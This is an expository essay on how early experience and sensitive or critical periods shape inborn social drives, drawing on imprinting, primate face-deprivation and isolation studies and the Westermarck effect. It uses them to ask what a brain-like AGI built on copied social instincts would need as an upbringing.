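# How upbringing and critical periods shape inborn social drives, and what a brain-like AGI would need

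## Why would a specification of social instincts have to include an upbringing?

Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical form of artificial general intelligence that would learn and choose by the same main algorithms as the human brain. Some AI safety researchers hope to make such a system safe by copying the inborn circuits behind human compassion and norm-following. Even if a designer managed this, the circuits would be part of a system that learns, and the designer would still have to decide what the system experiences while it learns. Biology gives some reason to think this decision matters. Monkeys raised in isolation and children who spent their first years in Romanian orphanages mostly had the normal inborn equipment of their species, yet many had lasting trouble dealing with others.

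An engineering specification describes a thing completely enough to build it and predict how it will behave. A list of social circuits is not complete enough, because the same list would fit both a sociable adult and a severely withdrawn one.

### Drives, learning and the social-instinct proposal

The best-developed version of the proposal comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who turned to AI safety research. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* he argues that the human brain runs a kind of model-based reinforcement learning that nobody has yet reproduced in a machine. Such a system builds a model of its surroundings, uses the model to predict the results of possible actions, and adjusts itself according to a score produced by its reward function. The human reward function makes pain bad and makes eating good when one is hungry, and Byrnes holds that every human desire, including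 the desire for justice, comes from it directly or indirectly. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that would produce random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero. The source code of a brain-like AGI would also have a slot for a reward function, and with the wrong code there, the system would not care whether people live or die.

Byrnes assigns scoring and learning to different parts of the brain. His Steering Subsystem, made up of the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains the innate drives, which are circuits that make some situations rewarding or unpleasant without prior learning. His Learning Subsystem, made up of the cortex, the striatum and related areas, acquires its content from scratch within a lifetime. In the magazine Asterisk, Adam Marblestone compares the Learning Subsystem to an artificial neural network whose connection strengths start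 out random. He also gives an example of why innate drives are not enough. Someone who makes a mistake in front of a scientist he admires will feel shame. The shame presumably draws on an inborn reaction, but no inborn circuit contains the concept of a scientist. That concept has to be learned, and what a person learns depends on what happens to him.

The strict division into two subsystems is Byrnes's hypothesis, and many researchers reject it. He says his opponents include most evolutionary psychologists, among them Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker, who think the cortex comes with inborn modules. He counts modellers such as Randall O'Reilly as supporters. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, calls the theory "far from validated in its details" and allows the steering structures some capacity to rewire themselves. As evidence for the theory, Marblestone cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen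 and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types lie in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where one would look for a large stock of special-purpose inborn machinery. In *Sensitive Periods in the Development of the Brain and Behavior* (2004), the neurobiologist Eric Knudsen gives a less clear-cut account, in which inborn mechanisms fix some circuits almost completely, as in the retina, and leave others open to change throughout life, as in parts of the hippocampus and amygdala. Most circuits fall in between, starting with a preferred pattern of connections that experience then confirms or shifts.

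The system will learn from whatever it experiences, so its specification needs an upbringing even if the cortex holds inborn content or the steering circuits change with experience. In the first case, a copy of the hypothalamus and brainstem leaves out part of what is inborn, and the designer has more to copy. In the second, a map of an adult's circuits already reflects that adult's childhood, and the designer needs to know which features are inborn and which came from experience.

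Byrnes distinguishes two routes to a safe brain-like AGI. In the "controlled AGI" route the designers settle what the system should be trying to do and build it to try to do that. In the "social-instinct AGI" route they reverse-engineer the innate drives behind human social and moral intuitions, edit them (dropping the lust for power, say) and install the result. Their confidence in the finished system then rests on their knowledge of the process that formed its goals, because nobody has written the goals down. He puts the idea, which he admits is somewhat oversimplified, as a sum:

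appropriate innate social instincts + appropriate life experience = an AGI with prosocial goals and values

A specification needs inborn social drives because experience alone does not suffice. People have raised wolves and chimpanzees from birth in affectionate human families, sometimes with gruesome results. It also needs an upbringing because people who grow up in very different cultures end up with systematically different ideas of a good life, and severe early deprivation has far greater effects.

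Byrnes gives upbringing less weight than instincts, and thinks it a good first approximation to ignore an AGI's childhood altogether. Through continual learning, which goes on after a system has been put to use, the AGI would in the long run settle into whatever suits its drives and the real world, much as grown children in a distant city drop habits that their parents worked hard to instil. But he adds that the long run may come too late if the system takes irreversible steps early. A specification should also include upbringing because designers need grounds for predicting how an AGI will turn out. If it resembled human beings in every respect, including childhood, they could look at how humans turn out. Byrnes does not expect this, because an AGI is unlikely to grow up with a human body in a human community, and the copy of the circuits will probably be incomplete. The designers would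 then need what Byrnes describes as a textbook nobody has written, an account of how instincts and experience combine that is good enough to predict the outcome of a combination that has never occurred.

### Kinds of dependence on experience

"Life experience" is broad, so a designer would want to know which parts of it matter. *Experience and Brain Development* (Greenough, Black and Wallace, 1987) draws a helpful distinction from developmental neuroscience between two ways in which a brain takes in information from outside.

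Experience-expectant development relies on input that nearly every member of the species receives. The young brain grows more connections than it will keep, and activity determines which of them survive. When a kitten first opens its eyes, somewhat less than half of the neurons in its primary visual cortex respond selectively to the orientation or direction of movement of what it sees. After several weeks in normal light, nearly all of them are sensitive to orientation, but without patterned light they gradually lose this sensitivity. Experience-dependent development stores information specific to one individual's life, such as where the food is. Rats that lived about a dozen to a large cage, with toys that the experimenters changed daily, had 20 to 25 per cent more connections per neuron in the upper visual cortex than rats that lived alone in bare cages. Comparable housing also enlarged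 the branching of neurons in adult and even middle-aged rats, so this kind of change has no obvious age limit.

Animals can suffer permanent harm if an experience they need for development never comes, but Greenough and colleagues explain that sensory systems perform much better by using experience that can be relied on. The genes need only outline the wiring. Knudsen gives the example of depth perception, which has to fit the exact distance between an individual's eyes, and no genome could contain that distance in advance.

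Social development seems to involve both kinds. A newly hatched chick needs a parent near it, and almost every chick has one, but the chick has to learn which bird that is. Other cases fit neither kind well. In some reptiles, for example, the temperature of the nest determines whether an egg becomes male or female (Frankenhuis and Walasek, 2019, *Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods*). Every egg is prepared for either temperature, and neither outcome is a defect. If some part of human social development works like this, a harsh childhood would select one of several prepared outcomes rather than simply leave development unfinished.

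A sensitive period is a stage of life when an experience has a larger effect than it would at other times. A critical period is a sensitive period whose effects on the brain are irreversible, even if normal experience follows. Two bird examples that Knudsen reviews show the difference. A young barn owl calibrates a midbrain map that it uses to locate sounds, and if experimenters distort its hearing or vision at that age, it acquires a distorted map. It can still acquire a normal map after the juvenile period, given normal senses and rich enough surroundings, so the period is sensitive but not critical. Chicks and ducklings imprint on a parent within a few days of hatching, and this period is critical because later experience does not change the preference.

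The literature does not always follow this usage. Nelson, Zeanah and Fox (2019), in *How Early Experience Shapes Human Development*, write "critical period" throughout because the phrase is familiar, but note that nearly all the cases they describe are probably sensitive periods. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin (2020), in *Sensitive periods in human development*, advise against defining sensitive periods by age at all, arguing that other kinds of learning also vary with age and that experience shifts the timing of sensitive periods. They would reserve the term for windows of experience-expectant learning. That is reasonable for neuroscientists, but the broader definition, which Frankenhuis and Walasek also use, has the advantage here of assuming nothing about mechanism, so we can ask whether a plant or a machine has sensitive periods.

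### What evidence each claim needs

Showing that social development has a critical period takes much more evidence than showing that deprived children did badly. Harm after deprivation shows that an input matters. To show a sensitive period, researchers must find that the same deprivation, or the same remedy, has different effects at different ages. To show a critical period, they must also find that late remedy fails.

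In an invented example, researchers isolate animals of three social species for three months, starting either at birth or at age two, and score their social behaviour one month after the isolation ends. Animals that were never isolated score 100. Some of those isolated from birth later spend a year in good company as adults, and the researchers then score them again.

| What is true of the species | Never isolated | Isolated from birth | Isolated at two years | Isolated from birth, retested after a year of company in adulthood |
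|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs company, at any age | 100 | 40 | 40 | 100 |
| Has a sensitive period | 100 | 40 | 85 | 90 |
| Has a critical period | 100 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

Researchers who compared only animals that were never isolated with animals isolated from birth would see scores fall from 100 to 40 in all three species, so they could not tell the species apart. The third column of scores distinguishes the top row from the other two. Only the last column distinguishes a sensitive period from a critical one.

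Researchers have filled in all of these columns for vision, shown in the bottom row. Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin recount that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel sewed one eyelid shut in young animals. They found permanent changes in the visual cortex if the eye was closed during a certain window in the first months of life, but none if it was closed later. Giving both eyes normal vision after the window does not restore the typical pattern in the cortex.

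Studies of people are seldom so well controlled. If every child enters an institution at birth, a child's age on leaving equals the length of the stay, and no statistical method can separate their effects. If institutional life lowered a child's score on some test by two points a month, regardless of age, a child who left at six months would lose 12 points and one who left at two years would lose 48. This would look like a sensitive period even though the child's age had no effect. Telling the two explanations apart requires children who entered at different ages and stayed equally long. *Mechanisms of neuroplasticity linking early adversity to depression* raises this difficulty about institutional studies in general.

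Duration is one of several rival explanations for an apparent sensitive period. Deer, Harrall and colleagues (2024), in *Sensitive periods and other timing hypotheses in developmental psychopathology*, describe a sequence of tests comparing a sensitive-period model with one in which all earlier exposures count and one in which only the most recent counts. *Childhood Maltreatment, Depression, and Suicidal Ideation* uses a stricter criterion, requiring that maltreatment at one or two adjacent ages predict the outcome better than its total duration, its severity and the number of its kinds. Even a result that meets this criterion may be only a correlation. Losing a parent also causes both stress and deprivation, so a child's later difficulties may come from the stress rather than the deprivation.

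It is harder still to establish that late remedies fail, because that claim covers remedies nobody has tried. Juvenile songbirds stop learning songs from a tape recorder at a certain age, but Knudsen reports that long afterwards they can still learn from a live adult that interacts with them while singing. An experimenter who tested only recordings would have concluded too soon that the period had ended.

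The opposite mistake is to infer from good behaviour that nothing was permanently lost. Some children with an early squint never develop stereoscopic vision but judge depth very well from other cues, so only a specific test reveals the deficit. Social behaviour draws on many circuits at once, so we should expect it to hide deficits in the same way. Some timing effects in the orphanage studies faded as the children grew older, and Nelson and colleagues suggest compensation by other circuits as one explanation. This matters to a designer because a system that makes up for a missing capacity in familiar situations may fail to do so in a new one.

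### What a full specification would list

A specification of social instincts that took all this into account would have at least five kinds of entry.

1. The circuits: what each one detects, and what reward or reaction it produces.

2. Their settings, meaning how strong each circuit is relative to the rest. Byrnes thinks that the circuits behind schadenfreude and compassion are separable, so that a designer could turn the first down to zero and the second up beyond the human range. He expects side effects.

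3. The inputs that the circuits require. For higher social abilities these remain largely unknown, according to Gabard-Durnam and McLaughlin, and experimenters can hardly remove them one at a time. Some may come from the infant's own doing. Greenough and colleagues suggest that a baby's smiles and noises could draw from its caretaker the sort of speech it needs to hear, in which case a system that cannot smile might go without the speech.

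4. The timing of each input, including the order. Circuits that process complex information depend on simpler ones, and experience cannot shape them properly until the simpler ones work reliably.

5. What happens when an input is missing. Absence and distortion have different effects here. A young songbird that hears no song at all stays able to learn its species' song much later than one that has heard and memorised an abnormal song. The extension is temporary, though: a bird that hears nothing throughout the whole period sings a highly abnormal song as an adult. A designer with this entry in hand could tell whether supplying a missed input late was still worth trying.

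## How can an inborn social drive depend on early experience?

Genes can build a drive but leave part of it to experience. A chick, for example, has to learn which bird is its parent. Biologists call this learning filial imprinting, and they have studied it closely enough to separate the inborn part from the learned part.

### Imprinting in chicks

The process starts with preferences that chicks have before they have seen anything. Experimenters can hatch chicks in the dark and control what they see first, which nobody could do with human babies. *When shapes are more than shapes* reports that these chicks approach face-like patterns, things that start moving by themselves and things that change speed. They also favour a stuffed jungle fowl, which resembles the presumed ancestor of the domestic chicken, and *Visual Imprinting in Birds* attributes this preference to the arrangement of its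 eyes and mouth.

These preferences are crude. McCabe (2026) reports in *Filial Imprinting* that the chicks will also approach a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator. The preference for the fowl does not appear in chicks that sit quietly in a dark incubator, but putting them in a running wheel is enough to make it appear. So even the inborn preference depends on experience, though this experience contains no information about hens.

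For about the first three days after hatching, the chick learns the appearance of whatever it follows. Fifteen minutes with a brightly lit rotating box can produce a preference that lasts at least two days. Chicks take longer to learn to tell apart hens with similar plumage, and in one experiment they managed it after four 50-minute sessions. Early on, they go through a phase of preferring things slightly different from the familiar object. McCabe thinks this helps a chick collect views of its mother from several angles and in different light.

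The preference then becomes harder to change. McCabe describes chicks that trained with either a red box or a blue cylinder, for 15 minutes or an hour. The next day, the 15-minute and one-hour groups preferred their own object about equally. Seeing the other object between training and testing weakened the preference, but less so after longer training. Sleep after training also affects the preference. Researchers usually measure preference as the percentage of a chick's approach that it directs at the familiar object, with 50 meaning no preference. Chicks that could rest during the period from five to eleven hours after the start of training scored 85 on average. Chicks that experimenters kept disturbing during that period, and let rest only afterwards, scored 56 and showed no evidence of imprinting.

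The inborn preference and the learned one depend on partly separate brain mechanisms. Chicks store what they learn about the object they imprint on in a small region of the forebrain. Damage to this region eliminates a learned preference for a box but only partly removes one for a stuffed fowl. McCabe also reports that a neurotoxin can impair imprinting without affecting the inborn preference.

In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) gave day-old chicks three 40-minute sessions with either a rotating red box or a rotating stuffed fowl, while playing a hen's calls. Ten minutes later, the box-trained chicks had the stronger preference for their object. By the next day, their preference had dropped to the level of the fowl-trained chicks, whose preference had stayed the same. The experimenters then showed some chicks the other object for 40 minutes. A day after that, those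 that had started with the fowl still preferred it (67 per cent), while those that had started with the box had no preference (48 per cent).

The chicks can attach to a box, but their inborn preference still draws them towards something more like a hen. However, the chicks were about two days old when the second object was introduced, so the experiment does not show whether a box preference would give way after the imprinting period had ended. The box also had features that attract chicks without any training. *Assessing preferences for adult versus juvenile features in young animals* (Freeland, Emmerson and colleagues, 2024) found that newly hatched chicks spontaneously approach things that are red and large. The chicks might have attached less readily to a small grey box without the recorded calls.

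Byrnes sketches a circuit that would produce this kind of learning, using goslings as his example. A crude detector in the midbrain sends a teaching signal whenever the gosling sees something enough like a mother, and a second circuit learns to respond to whatever the gosling is seeing at that moment. When the critical period ends, the teaching signal stops for good and the second circuit keeps its settings. Byrnes offers this as an exercise and is not confident that goslings work this way. One difficulty is that the rest of the brain keeps learning. If that changes what the second circuit's inputs represent, the circuit could gradually stop recognizing the mother because its settings are fixed.

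### How an inborn circuit could connect with a learned concept

People have social reactions to things much more abstract than a moving hen. A person may be thrilled, for example, to hear from one acquaintance that another finds him attractive. As with shame in front of an admired scientist, the reaction would be inborn but the concepts learned. No gene could specify in advance which neurons will represent a particular acquaintance. Byrnes calls the task of connecting inborn reactions to learned concepts the symbol grounding problem, and he proposes a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026).

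It begins with detectors much like the chick's. Circuits in the brainstem respond to rough patterns typical of a conspecific (a member of one's own species), which in humans would include faces, voices and a human gait. Byrnes proposes that these circuits all switch on a single signal, which he labels "thinking of a conspecific". He does not know where in the brain this signal is, but his best guess is a group of cells in the hypothalamus. Some evidence from birds is compatible with this guess, since *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* links chicks' response to changes of speed to cells in the hypothalamus and the neighbouring septum.

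The detectors work only on what the senses deliver, whereas people also react to those who are absent. Byrnes explains this with predictors, which are small learning circuits, mostly in the striatum and amygdala. A predictor receives the current thought as its input and learns whether the inborn signal is likely to accompany it. Byrnes describes the learning in words, but a standard rule of this type is

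new prediction = old prediction + learning rate × (signal − old prediction)

Suppose the learning rate is 0.2 and the signal equals 1 whenever a person is present. After one meeting, the thought of that person gives a prediction of 0.2, and after ten, about 0.89. Eventually the thought alone can switch on the signal. If the signal never occurs, the prediction stays at zero.

A predictor could also learn the wrong thing. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, the predictor might learn to associate the singer with alarm. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by controlling attention and the learning rate. The spider draws the person's attention away from the daydream, and the predictor learns while he is attending to what he sees, since its learning rate is zero or close to it during a daydream.

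Byrnes uses the same kind of control to explain how people register the feelings of others. Each person learns which thoughts go with his own pleasure or pain. When the conspecific signal comes on, it turns attention away from his own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. During that time, the part of the cortex that represents feelings settles into whatever fits the other person, and a predictor trained on his own feelings now predicts hers. A learned association between her expression and the idea of distress would be enough for this, even if he doesn't consciously take her point of view.

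What the brain does with the report depends on two further quantities. One is whether it classes the other person as friend or enemy, and the other is arousal, which reflects how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. The motivation that results is roughly

arousal × friend-or-enemy value × the other's apparent pleasure

If a friend counts as +1 and pain as −1, multiplying them gives −1, so a friend's pain is unpleasant. An enemy counts as −1, so the product is +1 and an enemy's pain is pleasant. The same circuit therefore produces both compassion and spite. Byrnes calls the drive to have others feel good "Sympathy Reward."

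He argues that this circuit also produces Approval Reward, the drive to have others think well of oneself. Eye contact strongly activates the conspecific signal, and when Ann makes eye contact with Ben, she is usually thinking about him. Ben's circuit is therefore often most active when Ann's pleasure or displeasure is about him. Over many such moments, Ben comes to want Ann to be pleased with him in particular.

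This last step gives experience a large role. According to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, the balance between the two drives depends on when the circuit has been active in a person's life. Someone who hardly reacts to people in the background but reacts strongly when they address him would end up caring more about approval than about others' welfare. Byrnes traces such differences mainly to inborn differences in arousal, but surroundings could presumably produce them too. A child whom adults constantly addressed, but who seldom watched them deal with one another, would have a similar history of activation. If so, two learners with identical circuits could differ in how much they care about others' welfare and how much they want approval.

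Byrnes is confident about the detectors and predictors, fairly confident about attention, and much less confident about compassion and approval, for which he calls his circuits oversimplified at best. As one direct test, he suggests finding a face detector in the brainstem, tracing its outputs, and studying each place they reach.

### A childhood without people

Byrnes's sketch does not cover a childhood without people, but we can work out what the circuit would do. Suppose machines feed and warm a child who never meets anyone. Her detectors are normal but have almost nothing to detect, except perhaps her own voice. The predictors receive no signal to learn from, and her cortex forms no concept of a person. She has felt pain, but has had no chance to associate it with a grimace on someone else's face.

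If she meets people years later, the detectors can still fire. The conspecific signal comes on, but the report on how the other person feels is empty or wrong, and nothing has established whether this person is a friend. Arousal, on the other hand, is probably high. Byrnes thinks that strong arousal without evidence of anything good is unpleasant in itself, because the brain then treats a high-stakes situation as bad by default. His circuit would therefore lead us to expect fear rather than indifference, even though the genes had built every part correctly. (Isolated monkeys do in fact often behave fearfully in company.)

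Photographs on the walls would change some of this. The faces would switch on the signal, the child would learn what people look like, and the predictors would connect the two. But photographs would never feed or comfort her, so she would have little basis for classing people as friends. The eyes in a portrait also seem to look at the viewer whatever she does. Her Approval Reward would have no approval to learn from, since nothing she did would make the faces look more or less pleased. Films could add gait and voices, but the people in them still would not respond to her.

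Experience thus has at least two roles in the development of a social drive. It gives the cortex material from which to form concepts, and it creates occasions on which an inborn signal fires. Experiments with monkeys have partly separated these roles.

### Pictures of threat and hidden faces

In 1966 the psychologist Gene Sackett described monkeys that he had kept in isolation from birth to the age of nine months. They saw no other animals, only coloured slides of monkeys doing various things and of other subjects. Pictures of infants and of threatening monkeys had the strongest effects. Between about 80 and 120 days of age, the monkeys became very disturbed at the threat pictures, although no monkey had ever threatened them, and they rarely touched the lever that displayed those pictures. Sackett concluded that the fear was inborn and appeared at a set stage of development.

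Kittens react similarly to pictures. Macmillan's *Innate Releasing Mechanism in Cats* reports that at about six weeks, kittens raise their fur and arch their backs the first time they see a picture of a cat in a threatening posture, but do not react to a scrambled version. Sackett's monkeys, however, had looked at slides of monkeys for weeks before their fear appeared, so they may have learned from the slides what a monkey face looks like.

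Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant monkeys for 6 to 24 months without letting them see any face. He reported that they still preferred faces in photographs and could tell individual faces apart, whether human or monkey. He then let them see only human or only monkey faces for a month. They soon could tell apart faces of that species but not the other, and had marked difficulty regaining the lost ability. Sugita inferred that monkeys are born with an ability to process faces, and that early experience narrows it.

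Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They raised three macaques by hand while wearing welders' masks, and compared them with four that grew up among other monkeys. Ordinary macaques develop face patches, areas of the visual cortex that respond more to faces than to objects, by about 200 days of age. In brain scans, the three monkeys raised without seeing faces had weak and inconsistent face-selective responses or none, but their areas for hands, bodies and scenes were in roughly the usual places. They also looked longer at hands than at faces in pictures that contained both, whereas the other monkeys looked longer at the faces.

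Arcaro and colleagues argue from this evidence that monkeys have no inborn tendency to look at faces. They propose that monkeys learn to look at whatever is important in their surroundings, and that the looking then shapes the cortex. For the deprived monkeys, this would include the gloved hands of the staff who fed and played with them. They also dispute the usual reading of Sugita's results, pointing out that his deprived monkeys showed no statistically significant preference for faces over objects or ability to tell faces apart. *Face processing in animal models* nevertheless counts both Sugita's work and a study of three-week-old rhesus monkeys that had not seen faces as evidence for an inborn response.

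The animals' ages may explain part of the disagreement. To avoid exposing the deprived monkeys to faces, Arcaro and colleagues did not test where they looked until they were over 90 days old. An inborn preference could have been present at three weeks and then faded from disuse. They acknowledge this, but reply that a preference that fades without exposure to faces is weak and hard to distinguish from a learned one. That may be true for a theory of the visual cortex, but a weak early bias could matter a great deal in an account of social drives, because it would only have to direct the infant's gaze long enough for learning to start. The studies also used different species, Japanese macaques in Sugita's and rhesus macaques in Arcaro's. Finally, a slight bias towards faces might not show up when the alternative is hands, which the monkeys had seen bring every meal.

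This evidence doesn't settle whether Byrnes's face detector exists, because he places it in the brainstem and the missing patches are in the cortex. In *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain*, Leopold and Averbeck (2022) cite recordings of neurons in the superior colliculus, a part of the midbrain, that respond very quickly to face-like patterns. But the recordings come from adult macaques that had already seen many faces.

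After the deprivation in the masked-carer experiment, all three monkeys joined groups of juveniles and, according to Arcaro and colleagues, integrated normally. They had been able to hear and smell other monkeys throughout, and people had handled and played with them several times a day. Apparently a young macaque can go without seeing faces for most of its first year and still get on with others if it has responsive company. But this is a brief remark about three animals, without measurements, and subtler problems could have gone unnoticed. The visual deficit did last. Arcaro and Livingstone (2024) add in *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* that the face areas never became as strong as in ordinary monkeys, even after the animals began to see faces. They leave open whether a critical period had ended or the monkeys had seen too few faces since.

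Company may also sharpen some responses that are present without it. Researchers compared 20 infant macaques raised by their mothers with 16 raised by people and given limited monkey company. Over the first 13 weeks, both groups looked longer at faces looking at them than at faces looking away. Only the mother-raised infants showed a growing interest in direct gaze in particular. If eye contact produces Approval Reward, a designer would want to know more about this response.

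### Values that the circuit leaves open

Experience can also set a value in a circuit that is otherwise complete. For example, many animals avoid mating with close relatives. Since genes cannot encode which individuals are an animal's siblings, they can instead encode a rule such as "avoid mating with those you grew up with", and early experience determines whom the rule covers.

McCabe describes a version of this in birds. Young adult male Japanese quail prefer females that look slightly different from the birds they shared a nest with, and quail of both sexes prefer first cousins to the individuals they grew up with. Domestic chickens also prefer slight novelty, but they lose this preference if experimenters destroy the forebrain region used for imprinting soon after hatching, which suggests that the adult choice relies on a memory from the first days of life.

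The human counterpart is the Westermarck effect. In 1891 Edvard Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together in early childhood feel little or no sexual attraction to each other as adults. Siblings normally grow up together, so a test requires unrelated children who did too, such as those raised communally in small same-age groups on Israeli kibbutzim. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported that, among nearly 2,800 marriages of people who had grown up in kibbutzim, none was between two people who had shared a group without interruption for their first six years.

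A harsher test comes from Taiwan, where some families adopted a small girl and later married her to their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who first met as adults.

Critics have explained both findings without an inborn mechanism. A kibbutz group contained only a few possible partners, and women often married older men, so marriages within a group would have been uncommon anyway. In 2009, Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai reported on interviews with 60 people who had grown up in kibbutzim. Few described an aversion to their peers, and many remembered indifference or attraction. In Taiwan, families often treated adopted daughters badly, and marriages of this type had low status. Wolf replied that the effect depended on the girl's age at adoption and was strongest when she had arrived before about three, whereas all such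 marriages had low status. This answers the objection about status better than the one about bad treatment, since girls adopted earlier also had more years of bad treatment.

Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed in 2007 that people use two cues to detect siblings. An older child sees the mother caring for a newborn. A younger child, who cannot have seen this, relies on how long the two have lived together. In their data, these cues predicted both generosity towards a sibling and disgust at the idea of sex with one. If they are right, one early experience sets a value that at least two drives depend on.

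A monkey that never sees a face seems to lose some ability to process faces, but a child who grows up alone can still avoid siblings and simply has none to avoid. In sibling avoidance, the more likely fault is a wrong value, as when the rule classifies an unrelated playmate as a sister. This fault would be easy to overlook, because the circuit works just as smoothly with the wrong value as with the right one.

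### Is the drive itself learned?

Some psychologists and neuroscientists think that infants learn to want company. They reject the assumption we have made so far, that evolution supplies a drive towards other people which experience then completes. Their theory starts from allostasis, the continual adjustment of the body's internal state to meet its needs. A newborn cannot manage this alone, so someone else has to feed it, keep it warm and calm it down, and the relief is rewarding. The infant's brain learns that a certain face, voice and smell predict relief, and the person who brings it becomes rewarding too. After many repetitions, the infant becomes attached to that person and interested in people generally.

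In the allostasis account, as in Byrnes's predictors above, an expectation changes in proportion to the difference between what the brain predicted and what happened. The two accounts differ about the teaching signal. For Byrnes, part of it comes from detectors tuned to other people. In the allostasis account, changes in the infant's own body are enough, and other people matter because they cause those changes.

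This would add a good deal to what the environment must provide. Besides keeping the infant company, someone would have to relieve its needs reliably enough for it to learn to connect company with relief. The theory predicts trouble whenever something disrupts that connection, for example if a mother is severely depressed or a child has no parents. The theory also requires a learner that has needs and cannot meet them without help. An infant that could regulate its own temperature, food and distress from birth would have no reason to become social, whatever company it had.

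Supporters of the theory point out that the large cortical networks active in adult social life are largely missing in newborns, and that early care affects adult behaviour. For example, the daughters of inattentive rat mothers become attentive mothers if an attentive female raises them. Neither finding counts strongly against Byrnes's view, because he also expects the cortex to start without social knowledge, and an inborn drive that needs early care would explain the rat finding equally well.

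Imprinting is harder for the theory to explain, because chicks become attached to a rotating box that neither feeds nor warms them. Chicks also approach faces before anyone has cared for them. But human infants are far more helpless than chicks and may rely more on learning. The two accounts are also partly compatible. A weak inborn bias could direct an infant's attention to people, and the infant could then learn to value them through the relief they provide. The infant would then need both to see people and to be helped by them.

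### Self-tuition and the order of learning

Besides receiving experience from its environment, a young animal seeks some out, which Leopold and Averbeck call self-tuition. In their proposal, the hypothalamus acts as tutor and the telencephalon, which includes the cortex, striatum and most of the amygdala, as student. The hypothalamus drives the animal to suckle, explore and play. These activities keep the animal alive or occupied, and they also expose the telencephalon to the experiences that train it. As the telencephalon learns, it gradually takes control.

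Leopold and Averbeck's clearest example is suckling. A newborn mammal finds the nipple partly by responding to its mother's pheromones, which requires no learning. While feeding, it learns the individual smells of its mother and siblings, which it later uses to recognise them. In the simplest version of the proposal, the tutor would not need any direct connection to the student, because it could teach entirely through the animal's behaviour. There are several such connections, however, and Leopold and Averbeck think these give the hypothalamus further influence over what the animal does. Their article is a theoretical synthesis rather than a test, but it identifies one way development could fail even in surroundings full of suitable things to see. If an animal could not approach, touch or play, it would miss experiences that its drives would normally have led it to.

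A more speculative proposal comes from jpyykko, a commenter in an online discussion of Byrnes's ideas, who suggested that a chain of developmental windows links social instincts to learned concepts. Each link has a trigger, a response and an emotion. For ducklings, these are a large moving object, following it, and a feeling of safety. The emotion rewards learning a simple concept, which can then become part of the trigger for a later link. Genes might specify reactions to eyes and voices, from which a child learns what an agent is, then what a member of its own group is, and eventually who Rita is. The child could then react to "Rita won a trophy", even though genes could never specify that reaction directly.

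Imprinting involves a short chain of this kind, in which an inborn preference selects an object and learning follows. Researchers have applied the idea to human infants. McCabe describes a theory in which one process directs newborns' attention to faces and a second learns about those faces. The rest of the longer chain is conjecture, and at least one of its proposed ages looks wrong. jpyykko says the window for eyes opens after about eight weeks, when infants can focus better, but McCabe reports that newborns already attend to patterns resembling faces.

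The proposal would still matter to anyone deciding which experiences to provide, because it implies that failures are hard to trace. A child who never learned to pick out agents might later show no rivalry or loyalty. An observer could easily conclude that those instincts were missing and try to add them, when the actual problem began months or years earlier.

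## What did Harlow's isolation experiments show?

From the 1950s to the 1970s, the psychologist Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin raised rhesus monkeys alone or with various substitutes for company. Monkeys that spent at least their first six months alone could not play, mate or care for their young normally. For years the researchers thought the damage was permanent, but in 1971 Harlow and his student Stephen Suomi reported that four such monkeys had become almost normal after six months with younger companions.

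### Total isolation

Harlow, Dodsworth and Harlow (1965), in *Total social isolation in monkeys*, studied infant monkeys kept alone in a steel chamber for 3, 6 or 12 months, starting a few hours after birth, with no contact with people or other animals. According to Knowt's *Total Social Isolation in Monkeys Study Notes*, the chamber was constantly lit and white noise masked most outside sounds, though a loud noise in the corridor could still make a monkey freeze. The laboratory called this total isolation, as distinct from partial isolation, in which a monkey lives alone in a bare wire cage but can see and hear others.

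After release, the isolates met ordinary monkeys of the same age in a playroom. Observers recorded how often each monkey explored, made contact, threatened and played, and how often it rocked, huddled or clasped itself.

Three months of isolation did little lasting harm. McKinney, Suomi and Harlow (1975) reviewed the laboratory's work in *Experimental Psychopathology in Nonhuman Primates* and described the disturbance as transient.

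Six months of isolation had far worse effects. *Social Recovery by Isolation-Reared Monkeys* (Harlow and Suomi, 1971) describes several pairs of six-month isolates that spent eight months in daily tests with ordinary age-mates. The isolates did worse on almost every measure, and the ordinary monkeys often attacked them without provocation. From about the fifth month of testing, the isolates began to play, but only with each other. They also learned to threaten other isolates, but never the ordinary monkeys.

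Monkeys isolated for 12 months showed no such recovery. Harlow and Clara Mears later wrote that these animals did not even explore or play in simple ways. The experimenters stopped the test after ten weeks because the ordinary monkeys were injuring the isolates, which did nothing to protect themselves. The laboratory kept the isolates for years and never saw any social ability in them. (A hostile blog post, *Monsters Harry Harlow and Stephen Suomi* (2010), quotes the passage at length.)

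Adult isolates also attacked monkeys that normal monkeys usually leave alone. McKinney and colleagues mention attacks on newborns, which normal monkeys rarely harm, and on dominant males, which normal monkeys know to avoid. Yet the isolates could still generally learn. *Development of Social Behavior in an Adult Total Isolate Rhesus Monkey* (Strongin, Gluck and Frank, 1977) cites earlier tests in which isolates did about as well as other monkeys except on complex tasks.

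### Age or duration?

In the 3-, 6- and 12-month groups, monkeys isolated for longer were also older when they first met others, and so were the age-mates they met. A one-year-old rhesus is stronger than a six-month-old and has had more practice at fighting. The playroom test therefore got harder as isolation got longer, which could explain some of the difference between the groups.

D. L. Clark varied the starting age instead, comparing early, intermediate and late isolation in a 1968 dissertation at Wisconsin. According to McKinney and colleagues, isolation has less effect unless it begins at or soon after birth. The most severe effects occur when isolation is total, starts at birth and lasts at least six months. According to teaching material from Columbia University, isolation after 18 months of age did not have such consequences.

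This is evidence of a sensitive period in the broad sense, but it does not show that the brain becomes less open to experience. A monkey isolated at 18 months has already spent a year and a half learning to play and to recognise a threat. Isolation may harm it less because it still has those skills.

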